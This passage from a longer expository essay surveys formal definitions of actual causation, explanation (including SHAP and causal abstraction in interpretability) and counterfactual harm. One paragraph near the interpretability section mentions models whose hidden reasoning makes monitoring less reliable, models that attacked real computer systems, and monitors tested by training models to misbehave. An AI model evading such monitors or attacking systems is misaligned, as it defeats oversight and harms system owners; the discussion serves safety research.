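However, the 2015 version no longer counts the lightning or the match by itself as a cause of the forest fire. Only the two together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause". The bodyguard's antidote is also only part of a cause, because the two examples have the same equations. Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under his definition.

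Some cases still require normality. Suppose the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. With the poison held fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote, so all three versions count the antidote as a cause of survival. Yet without the antidote there would have been no poison, so the victim would have survived anyway. Halpern would exclude the situation with poison but no antidote as abnormal, because it contradicts the assassin's behavior in the story.

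### How the choice of variables changes the answer

A modeller can change which events count as causes by choosing different variables, even if the facts stay the same. In the forest fire example, suppose the modeller adds a variable that is 1 if the match starts the fire without any lightning. Its actual value is 0. With the variable held at 0, the forest would not have burned without the lightning, so under the 2015 version the lightning is now a cause of the fire and the match isn't even part of one. The new equations have the same form as those for Suzy and Billy, with the match in Billy's role. If the modeller instead adds separate variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both", the lightning and the match each become causes.

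Halpern regards this as an advantage, because someone who includes a variable for how the fire started presumably cares about how it started. In 2008 he wrote that disagreements about causes are often disagreements about the model, and that the formalism at least makes these differences explicit. That is a benefit, but being able to choose the model also makes the definition hard to refute, because a defender can often answer a counterexample with another model of the same story that gives the expected answer.

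In an example invented by Clark Glymour and colleagues, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the first person disagrees with all four others, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority wins. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so they all go. Under the 2005 version, all five votes caused this result, including the three against it, while under the 2015 version only the first person's vote did. Halpern's intuition is that the first two votes were the causes. He gets this answer from all three versions by adding variables that record which rule decided the outcome.

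### Can examples show that a definition is right?

*Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay* (Glymour and colleagues, 2010) included the ranch in a broader attack on how philosophers had been testing definitions. They had used about a dozen stories, which the essay objected were a tiny fraction of the possible causal structures. With just three potential causes and one effect, all yes-or-no variables, there are 50,745 possible models even if the effect can't influence the causes. The three causes can depend on one another in 199 ways without going in a circle, and the effect can depend on them in 255 ways, which gives 199 × 255 models. Nobody has intuitions about that many cases, and new puzzles appear as the number of variables grows.

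*Introduction to Special Issue on 'Actual Causation'* (Baumgartner and Glynn, 2013) describes the alternative that Glymour and colleagues recommended. Researchers would propose general principles about actual causes, as Euclid did for geometry, and keep those that help people infer and control what happens. The researchers would not try to match every intuition and could accept small changes to the concept. This is close to Carnap's idea of explication.

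The number of possible models is a good reason not to conclude that a definition is right because it passes the standard tests, but a weaker reason not to reject one that fails a simple case. Someone who proposes a definition that implies Billy broke the bottle can't defend it by pointing to 50,000 other cases. Many of the models may also raise no new issue, in which case their number exaggerates how many separate judgements a definition has to get right.

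Ordinary people's judgements could serve as evidence, but they do not clearly favour any existing theory. *Following the FAD* tested theories of actual causation against such judgements and found that those that appeal to defaults, typicality and norms still fail in some simple cases. Robert Northcott has argued that cases like the rocks do not refute the simple but-for theory.

Halpern wrote in 2015 that he knew of no convincing way to argue that a definition is "right", and that "the best we can hope to do is to show that it is useful".

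This standard is harder to apply to actual causes than to general causal claims. If two statisticians disagree about whether a drug works, a large enough trial can show who is wrong. In the story of the rocks, everybody already agrees about what would have happened if either child had not thrown, but they could still disagree about what caused the bottle to shatter, and no further experiment would settle it.

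Christopher Hitchcock, a philosopher who has proposed definitions of his own, offers another reason for the difference. As Baumgartner and Glynn explain, he distinguishes the causal reasoning people use to make decisions from the kind they use to assign responsibility afterwards. The simple counterfactual idea works well for decisions. If Suzy wants the bottle broken and knows that Billy is about to throw, she only needs to know that it will break whether or not she throws. The case is puzzling only when someone asks afterwards who broke the bottle.

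### Recent proposals

Hitchcock gives an "incomplete selection" of 15 works that try to refine Pearl's approach to actual causes. Sander Beckers published one of the more recent alternatives in 2021. It builds on the NESS test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. In Beckers's version, a cause must guarantee the outcome through some network of variables, given certain facts about the situation, whatever values all other variables take. If the cause is replaced by an alternative, no part of that network can still guarantee the outcome.

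Beckers's definition gives the right answer for the rocks. It also makes the lightning and the match each a full cause of the forest fire, because each guarantees the fire whatever happens to the other. But it must then also count the bodyguard's unnecessary antidote as a cause of the victim's survival.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) instead removes the equations from the definition. In outline, A is a cause of B if both happened and there is some true statement C such that, if C had still been true but A had not happened, B would not have happened either. A must again include nothing superfluous. For Suzy's throw, C is the statement that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If C can only state the values of variables, this definition is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 one, but it also works for causes that the old one could not express, such as a person's belief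 that a vaccine is effective.

Without the restriction on C, any two events that happened would pass the main condition. For events A and B, C could be "A happened or B didn't". This is true, and if it had still been true without A, then B would not have happened. Halpern and Pass therefore define causes relative to a language that determines which statements C may be, so people can disagree about the language much as they used to disagree about the variables.

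In *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025), Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues proved that Halpern's 2015 definition is equivalent to a Lewis-style definition that doesn't involve setting a variable from outside. As with Church's and Gödel's definitions of computability, the equivalence doesn't prove the definition right. Other researchers have abandoned structural equations. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) instead defines causes within a logic of actions, for systems in which some quantities change continuously.

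Park and colleagues doubt that structural causal models can support a definition of actual causes. They point out that the existing definitions replace the question "what was the cause?" with "would the outcome have been the same if this had been different?", which they consider a different question. The definitions also assume that one set of equations describes both what people observe and what would happen if someone intervened. In their example, attending a revision class slightly affects students' exam results, but if the students knew they would pass regardless, none would attend. Each variable affects the other, so no structural causal model of the usual kind fits. They conclude that a definition would need further assumptions, but they don't propose any. Some philosophers have stopped looking for a single definition and argue that there are several concepts of actual cause.

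### Uses in engineering and law

In their review of Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour note that these theories are for situations in which almost everything except the cause is already known. This is often true of a computer program or a circuit, because the design supplies the equations. Engineers use software called a model checker to find out whether a chip can violate a requirement. If it can, the model checker produces an example of the failure, which may list hundreds of signals over many steps. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM used a version of the Halpern-Pearl definition to mark the values in such an example that caused the failure, so engineers know where to look. They used a fast approximation because finding the exact causes in large examples would take too long. A wrongly marked value wastes some of an engineer's time, but the tool can still be useful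 even if the definition has false positives.

*Causality and Decision-making* (2025) applies the same three conditions to models of security and other complex systems. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) want to use actual causes to explain automated decisions. They imagine a bank that checks only men's credit and rejects all women. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. By the but-for test, neither her sex nor her credit is a cause, because the bank would also have rejected a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit. Halpern's definition lets one hold fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check. With that fixed, she would have got the loan if she had been a man, so her sex was the cause.

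Checking the exact definitions takes too long in large models, because a program may have to try an enormous number of combinations of variables to hold fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues sample some of these combinations and give each potential cause a score instead of a yes or no. They prove that, under certain conditions, the true score is positive exactly when something is an actual cause in Halpern's sense, although a limited sample can miss rare cases. A score can also reflect differences that a yes-or-no definition ignores. For example, someone who drops a lit match beside a petrol pump seems more responsible for the fire than someone who drops one far away and happens to ignite the tail of a squirrel that then runs to the pump.

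In law, the formal definitions have mainly helped clarify existing tests. Legal scholars developed the NESS test for cases where the but-for test fails. Suppose Paula poisons Victoria's tea, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison takes effect. Whether the poison belongs to a set of conditions "sufficient" for Victoria's death depends on what "sufficient" means, which Halpern complained the NESS test did not clearly define. He supplied a definition based on the Halpern-Pearl approach, and the resulting test agreed with Halpern and Pearl's own definition of causation on all the examples in their 2005 paper.

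Pollution cases are harder. Suppose company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and all the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If 50 kilograms is enough, Halpern's 2015 definition counts the two companies together as a cause, but neither one alone. If it takes 80 kilograms, only A is a cause. Under the earlier versions, whether B is also a cause there depends on whether A could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms, which seems irrelevant to what B did.

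Halpern notes that the law would typically hold B partly responsible when 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. He suggests handling such cases with a separate measure of responsibility or blame. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure in 2004 that defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. In a two-candidate election won by 17 votes to 2, seven of the winner's other supporters would have to switch sides before one supporter's vote became decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/8. Blame also takes into account what people knew when they acted. B could therefore deserve some blame for the dead fish if it did not know how much A would dump when it dumped its own 60 kilograms.

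## Can a formula say what counts as an explanation?

No formula has become the accepted definition of an explanation, although philosophers have proposed several since 1948. Machine-learning researchers have added their own because they use models too complicated for anyone to follow. Some score how much each input contributed to a model's output, and others define when a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. Both kinds are useful, but a model can satisfy them without anyone learning why it behaves as it does.

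### Explanation as deduction

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event E means deducing it from laws of nature L and particular conditions C:

L₁, ..., Lₖ and C₁, ..., Cₘ together imply E.

The premises must be true, and at least one of the laws must be necessary for the deduction. If a car's radiator bursts on a frosty night, we can explain it by citing the water in the radiator, the temperature and the law that water expands when it freezes. Someone who knew all this the evening before could have predicted the burst, and Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanations and predictions have the same logical form.

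The best-known counterexample is a flagpole. Suppose the pole is 12 metres tall and the sun's angle makes shadows a third longer than the objects casting them. Since light travels in straight lines, the shadow must be 16 metres long, and this deduction explains its length. But the same law also lets us deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length. That deduction satisfies the definition too, yet the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 12 metres tall.

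In 1971, Wesley Salmon gave another example that the definition wrongly counts as an explanation. A man regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills. No man who regularly takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, so it follows that he won't. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but the pills are not the reason he doesn't become pregnant.

The definition also had a purely logical fault. In 1961 Rolf Eberle, David Kaplan and Richard Montague proved that Hempel and Oppenheim's version for a formal language let almost any law explain almost any fact. The fact could be derived from a weakened form of the law and a specially constructed "condition" that was true only because the fact was. Kaplan published a repair the same year. No such repair could remove the flagpole counterexample, because the equation that links height and shadow lets either be derived from the other.

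### Four repairs

Salmon first replaced deduction with statistical relevance. A factor C helps to explain why a member of group A has property B only if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

A man's chance of avoiding pregnancy is 100% with or without the pills, so the new definition excluded them from the explanation. It also allowed explanations of improbable events. Only about a quarter of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a disease of the brain, so nobody could deduce that a given patient would. But syphilis is relevant, because nobody without it gets paresis. The flagpole remained a problem, because learning the length of the shadow changes the probability that the pole is 12 metres tall.

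In 1984 Salmon therefore required an explanation to trace the physical processes that led to the event. Light passes the pole before it reaches the ground, so the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse. But a plant may die because its gardener didn't water it, even though no physical process connects the gardener to the plant. In 1995 Christopher Hitchcock pointed out another gap. When a chalked cue strikes a billiard ball, it passes on both chalk and momentum, and Salmon's account provides no way to tell that only the momentum explains where the ball goes.

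Philip Kitcher thought that science explains by deriving as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. People can explain the sizes of objects by how they were made and what has happened to them since. This pattern also covers objects that cast no shadow, so adding a pattern that derives sizes from shadows would gain nothing. Eric Barnes objected in 1992 that Newton's laws let astronomers calculate the planets' past positions from their later ones as easily as the reverse, so Kitcher's rule gives no reason to deny that the later positions explain the earlier ones.

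James Woodward's account, published in 2003, requires an explanation to show how the outcome would have differed if someone had changed something. A taller pole would have cast a longer shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a lamp wouldn't make the pole grow. The account fits experimental science well, and structural causal models can express it. But it leaves out some mathematical explanations. A mother can't divide 23 strawberries equally among three children because 23 isn't a multiple of three, and nobody could change that. Woodward also uses causal terms to define which changes are suitable, so his account doesn't define explanation independently of causation.

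Each account suits some explanations better than others, so philosophers have good reason not to have settled on one. None of these formulas takes into account what the person seeking an explanation already knows. Halpern and Pass recall Peter Gärdenfors's example of Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after working with asbestos for years. His job explains the illness to a stranger, but not to someone who already knew about the job and wants to know what else was involved. Halpern and Pass therefore define explanation relative to what a person knows.

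### Dividing the credit among inputs

When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to know which facts counted against them. Feature attribution addresses this by scoring each input. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the most popular method, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

SHAP borrows its formula from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who asked in 1953 how people who earn money together should divide it. Let v(S) be what a group S could earn without the others. Imagine that n players arrive one at a time in random order. Player i's share is the average amount that their arrival adds:

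φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S have arrived before i.

Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to everything the players gain by working together.
- Symmetry: two players who always add the same amount get equal shares.
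- Null player: someone who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two games are combined, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

Lundberg and Lee used a related set of conditions and concluded that any method not based on Shapley values must violate at least one of them. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) states those conditions more precisely and gives proofs that the original paper omitted.

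In SHAP the players are the model's inputs and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known. But a model can't usually run with inputs missing. As Hugh Chen and colleagues observed in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Shapley's formula is unique once there is a game, but turning a model into a game requires a further choice. There are two main options:

- The conditional version takes the average output over cases in which the known inputs have the values in question, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
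- The interventional version fixes the known inputs and draws the others from their usual distribution, ignoring any connection between them, so v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Suppose x₁ is the result of a fair coin toss, x₂ is a copy of x₁, and the model outputs x₁. On this toss, both inputs and the output are 1.

| Known inputs | v, conditional | v, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
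| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional game, either input reveals the toss, so whichever arrives first raises the value by 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Each arrives first half the time, so each gets 0.25. In the interventional game, x₁ adds 0.5 whenever it arrives and x₂ never adds anything, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.

Shapley's conditions don't settle which of these answers is right, because each is the only division that satisfies them for its own game. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that the conditional version violates the null-player condition if that condition is restated for models, so that an input that can never change the output must score zero. This seems to favour the interventional version, but the restatement already assumes that the score should describe the model and not the information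 in the data, which is what people disagree about.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defended the interventional version using Pearl's distinction between observing a value and setting it. They noticed that SHAP's official justification used conditional averages, which the software approximated with interventional ones. They argued that the theory was wrong to use conditional averages, so people who had tried to improve the software by making it more conditional had made it worse.

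Kjersti Aas and colleagues favored the conditional version. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts their objection that the interventional version tests the model on cases that never occur. In the example, it relies on what the model would output if x₂ were 1 and x₁ were 0. A real model may behave erratically on such inputs because its training data contained none. According to *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), defenders also argue that only the conditional version is consistent with the axioms of probability.

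Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues described the choice as a "catch-22" in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Chen and colleagues thought the choice should depend on the purpose. A loan applicant needs to know what the model responds to, while a biologist looking for genes linked to a disease cares about the data and would not want to miss a gene because the model used a close substitute.

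In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed a third option, which works out how setting one input would change the others. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ has no effect on x₁, and the scores are 0.5 and 0. If x₂ causes x₁, both scores are 0.25. This is a principled way to decide, but it requires already knowing what causes what. Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi counted at least four "Shapley values" for explaining models. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) notes that the popular program KernelSHAP approximates the interventional one. A reader who sees only a chart of SHAP scores can't tell which game produced them.

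### Whether the scores explain anything

An explanation of a model should at least depend on the model. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this for methods that highlight which parts of a picture influenced an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and in another test retrained it on randomly assigned labels. For some methods, including simple gradients, the highlighted areas changed as they should. But they hardly changed for guided backpropagation, which highlighted the outlines of objects much as an edge detector would, even after all the learned weights had been replaced.

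Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld replied in 2021 that some of these failures might come from the tasks. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a map for almost any classifier may highlight the object. Some of the original conclusions no longer held on tasks they designed to avoid this. Their reply weakens the case against particular methods, but it doesn't show that a convincing map is evidence of a correct explanation. Passing Adebayo's tests doesn't show that a method is right, either.

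Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues reported in 2022 that 21 of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had run into this. The researchers compared six methods, including KernelSHAP, and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most and even about whether an input had raised or lowered the output. Data scientists tended to resolve such disagreements with rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

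Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong. The two scores in the coin example differ because they measure different things. Tessa Han and colleagues showed in 2022 that eight popular methods all approximate the model with a simpler one, but differ in which nearby inputs they consider and how they measure error. This is a good defence of the formulas, but it is little help to an applicant who receives one chart and isn't told what it measures.

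In a 2024 paper, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limitation. Their theorem covers SHAP and other methods that meet two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and the scores for a sum of two models must equal the sum of each model's scores. If the possible models are flexible enough, as neural networks are, using these scores to predict whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output may be no better than random guessing.

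Suppose a credit model's only input is the number of credit cards a person has, and it gives 0 to people with no cards, 1.1 to people with four and 1 to people with five. If the baseline is having no cards, any method whose scores must add up to the change in the model's output will give an applicant's five cards a score of +1. The applicant might conclude that a sixth card would help, although the output already falls between four cards and five. The +1 correctly measures the total change from the baseline, but not the effect of adding another card.

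Defenders of SHAP can reply that it was never meant to predict the next step, and that the theorem concerns the worst case. If a model adds up a separate curve for each input, the interventional score is the curve's height at the person's value minus its average height. Plotting many people's scores then recovers the shape of the curve, including the fall after four cards. For the applicant's question, though, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the simpler method of changing the input slightly and running the model again.

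João Marques-Silva and others start from logic instead. In their definition, an explanation of a prediction f(x) is a smallest set S of inputs that guarantees it:

for every x′ that agrees with x on S, f(x′) = f(x),

where "smallest" means that no input in S can be dropped. An input is irrelevant if it belongs to no such set.

Suppose a bank rejects only people who have both a low income and debts. Half of its applicants have low incomes, half have debts, and the two are unrelated. An applicant with a high income and debts gets the loan. The high income alone guarantees the loan, so the debts are irrelevant by the logical definition. But SHAP scores the debts at −0.125 and the income at +0.375. Xuanxiang Huang and Marques-Silva found more extreme examples, in which the input with the largest SHAP score was irrelevant and a relevant one scored zero.

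Whether −0.125 is an error depends on what the applicant asked. Debts make rejection more likely among the bank's applicants in general, but they made no difference to someone whose income was enough. Marques-Silva and colleagues later proposed keeping Shapley's formula but changing the game it is applied to, so that irrelevant inputs get no credit.

The logical definition gives a guarantee that SHAP can't, but checking it is slow for large networks, and a guarantee about a picture may have to include most of its pixels. What counts as an explanation also depends on which inputs are considered possible, a choice that the definition leaves open and that divided users of SHAP. In the coin example, x₁ is the only explanation if x₂ could have differed from it. If x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁, x₂ alone also guarantees the output.

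Any method that uses only inputs and outputs can also misidentify the reasons for a decision. Urbaniak and colleagues applied SHAP to their imaginary bank, which rejects all women and checks only men's credit. SHAP attributes Alice's rejection about equally to her sex and her bad credit, although the bank never checked her credit. The conditional and interventional versions give the same result here if sex and credit are unrelated. A different bank that checked credit first and then rejected the remaining women would make the same decisions. An investigator has to look at the steps between input and output to tell the two banks apart.

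### Which algorithm a network carries out

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the calculations inside neural networks. A network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and each layer turns one list into another. Researchers want to know when these calculations amount to an algorithm that a person can understand.

Causal abstraction is the leading formal definition. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern developed it for causal models in general, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied it to networks. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every permitted change i,

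τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i).

Someone can then predict the effect of altering the network by making the matching change to the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that this equation alone doesn't show where the algorithm's variables are in the network. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each variable a separate group of neurons.

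*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a puzzle from animal psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether the left pair matches (B₁), then whether the right pair matches (B₂), and answers yes if B₁ = B₂.

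To test whether a network works this way, a researcher runs it on two matching pairs, for which the answer is yes. The researcher then replaces the activations thought to represent B₁ with those from another run, in which the left pair didn't match. With the same swap, the algorithm would output no. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output is the same as the algorithm's.

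In trained networks, a single neuron usually helps represent several things, so researchers look for a mapping that separates them. Geiger and colleagues could not find B₁ and B₂ in separate groups of neurons in a network trained on the puzzle. But the algorithm fitted after they rotated the space of activations to line up its axes with B₁ and B₂.

### Every algorithm at once

The definition doesn't require the mapping to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible mapping is allowed, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves it. Their theorem assumes that:

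- the possible inputs can be numbered, as sentences can;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer has some activations that would produce each possible answer;
- the network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

These assumptions are mild. If a layer retains all the information about the input, a complicated enough mapping can in effect recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do and set activations that make the network give that answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the mapping performs.

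The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but in experiments the definition also accepted some that couldn't. On the puzzle about pairs, flexible mappings reached over 80% accuracy with a network whose weights were random. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other, which the model should complete with the recipient's name. They achieved near-perfect accuracy even with untrained models, which are clear false positives because they have learned nothing about names or giving.

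The philosopher John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. He said that, on a loose definition of computation, the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern of moving molecules would match the program. David Chalmers and others answered that the parts of the system must also have the right causal relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that the new theorem is a stronger version of Searle's argument, because it holds even with that requirement.

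The obvious fix is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations and other linear mappings. Some evidence supports this restriction. In the largest language model for which Sutter and colleagues trained mappings, linear mappings approached perfect accuracy only as the model learned the task. But some networks appear to store information in ways that no linear mapping can separate, so the restriction may create false negatives. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

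In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that linear mappings can mislead too. They invented a false rule of English in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". A model that knows English doesn't follow this rule, but it has one direction in its activations that separates men from women and another that changes a verb from singular to plural. A linear mapping can link these directions, so that swapping "man" for "woman" also pushes the verb towards the plural. The test then suggests that the model follows the false rule.

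The same thing happened with a rule that researchers had thought plausible. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one to the tens column. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, that seemed to represent this step, since changing it could turn 91 into 81. But deleting the feature's two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the model hardly used the feature, though it isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

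The researchers could not find the carrying step with a plain rotation, but the mapping that succeeded was only slightly more flexible. They also proved that rotations can produce such illusions under stricter conditions. As a remedy, they propose inspecting the feature after finding it. When they mapped a real rule, that plural subjects take plural verbs, the direction that separated the inputs lined up with the one that changed the output, whereas for the false rule the two directions were at right angles.

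Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that on Woodward's view of explanation, even a contrived mapping is hard to fault, because it shows exactly how to control the network. They therefore recommend keeping the permissive definition of carrying out an algorithm, but argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do with new inputs. For example, if a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing pairs, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows.

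This requirement rules out at least some of the false positives. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained their flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Jing Huang and colleagues found that variables located with linear mappings help predict whether a model will get unfamiliar versions of a task right, such as comparing prices in a different currency. But predictions vary in accuracy, and that accuracy depends on which new inputs someone tries, so the formula alone can no longer determine what counts as an explanation.

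### Explaining less than everything

The largest interpretability teams have become less interested in complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now gives priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and the need for partial ones had become urgent. Anthropic's newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what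 they write catches misbehaviour less reliably. The company also has to investigate why its models have done things such as attacking real computer systems.

Some researchers still pursue the larger goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata reports that in an image model with a few ordinary design improvements, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. If individual neurons are the right variables, researchers will need no elaborate mapping, and the theorem about unrestricted mappings will matter much less, but they will still have to show how the neurons combine to produce a decision.

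Anthropic has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language, and it already uses monitors built on them. Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour. Researchers can test such a monitor without defining explanation, by training a model to misbehave in a known way and checking whether the monitor reports it.

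## How are formal definitions of harm, agency, deception and general intelligence faring?

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of any of these four concepts. Statisticians have made the most use of definitions of harm, which they build into rules for choosing treatments. Definitions of agency and deception have led to theorems, but people who test language models mostly rely on looser criteria. General intelligence has several numerical measures, and for a time a contractual definition of it affected how much OpenAI would owe Microsoft.

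### Two definitions of harm

According to the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. Let U measure how well off a person is. If someone takes action a and the outcome is y, the harm compared with a default action ā is

h = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)},

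where the sum covers every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. The formula ignores cases in which the default would have been worse.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but half of the people treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it. Compared with no treatment, the expected harm is therefore zero for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues think doctors would prefer treatment 1, and they suggest maximising U − λh, where a larger λ gives more weight to avoiding harm.

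Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, started from Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause. Under their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- the outcome is worse for the person than a default level of welfare d;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

A standard test for definitions of harm is a case in which Alice thinks of giving Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so the simple philosophical account implies that Alice harmed him, when she merely failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues avoid this by making "Alice keeps her clubs" the default action. Her action is then compared with itself, so it can't be worse than the default. Beckers and colleagues set the default level of welfare at having no clubs, and Bob isn't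 below it. If Bob had already paid for the clubs, both teams would change the default and conclude that Alice harmed him.

In another test, Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the simple account implies that Alice did no harm. The basic formula of Richens and colleagues gives the same wrong answer, so they offer a second version that counts only some of the routes by which an action affects the outcome. Here, it leaves out Alice's effect on Eve and compares what happened with a case in which neither of them steals the clubs. Bob keeps his clubs in that case, so Alice harmed him. Beckers and colleagues reach this answer similarly, because Halpern's definition lets them hold fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing.

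Both teams knew of these cases when they wrote their definitions, so handling them correctly is weak evidence for either definition. Each definition also has settings that a user can adjust to get the expected answer. Beckers and colleagues complain that their rivals give no rule for choosing which routes to count, but they themselves give no general rule for choosing the default level of welfare, and regard this flexibility as an advantage. In their example, a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

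They also imagine a self-driving car that steers into a fence to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle. The crash injures the car's driver, Bob, less badly than the collision would have. They classify this as harm, but not as "strict harm", because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, since he could have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes that option, and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him. The definition can't settle the dispute, but applying it shows that the dispute is about which options the car had.

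New cases are more revealing, and Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm seems to give a false positive in one from Richens and colleagues. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to attempt a rescue. An enemy sniper then shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried to help, a different sniper would have shot the soldier, so he would have died either way. The definition still implies that the officer harmed him, because it lets us suppose that the officer attempts a rescue while the other sniper holds fire.

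The two treatments are also a difficult case for Beckers and colleagues' definition, under which a treatment harms a patient who dies if any other available option would have saved them. In Richens and colleagues' model, 20% of patients die with each treatment, and four-fifths of those would have survived with the other. If the default is survival and all the options are available, each treatment therefore harms 16% of patients, and the definition can't explain why doctors would prefer treatment 1. Its defenders could compare each treatment only with no treatment, but then they too would need a default action.

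### Harms that nobody can observe

A clinical trial can't measure this kind of harm, because nobody sees what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment. If 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive, the share of treated patients who died because of the treatment could be anywhere from zero to 20%. Treatments 1 and 2 would produce identical trial results, so only someone who knew how they worked could tell which one was killing people.

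Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, add that counting the people harmed can produce a circular ranking of treatments. Their example uses three hypothetical options for tuberculosis. The numbers in brackets rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have a dormant infection (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop a highly drug-resistant infection (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
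| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop a less resistant infection (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

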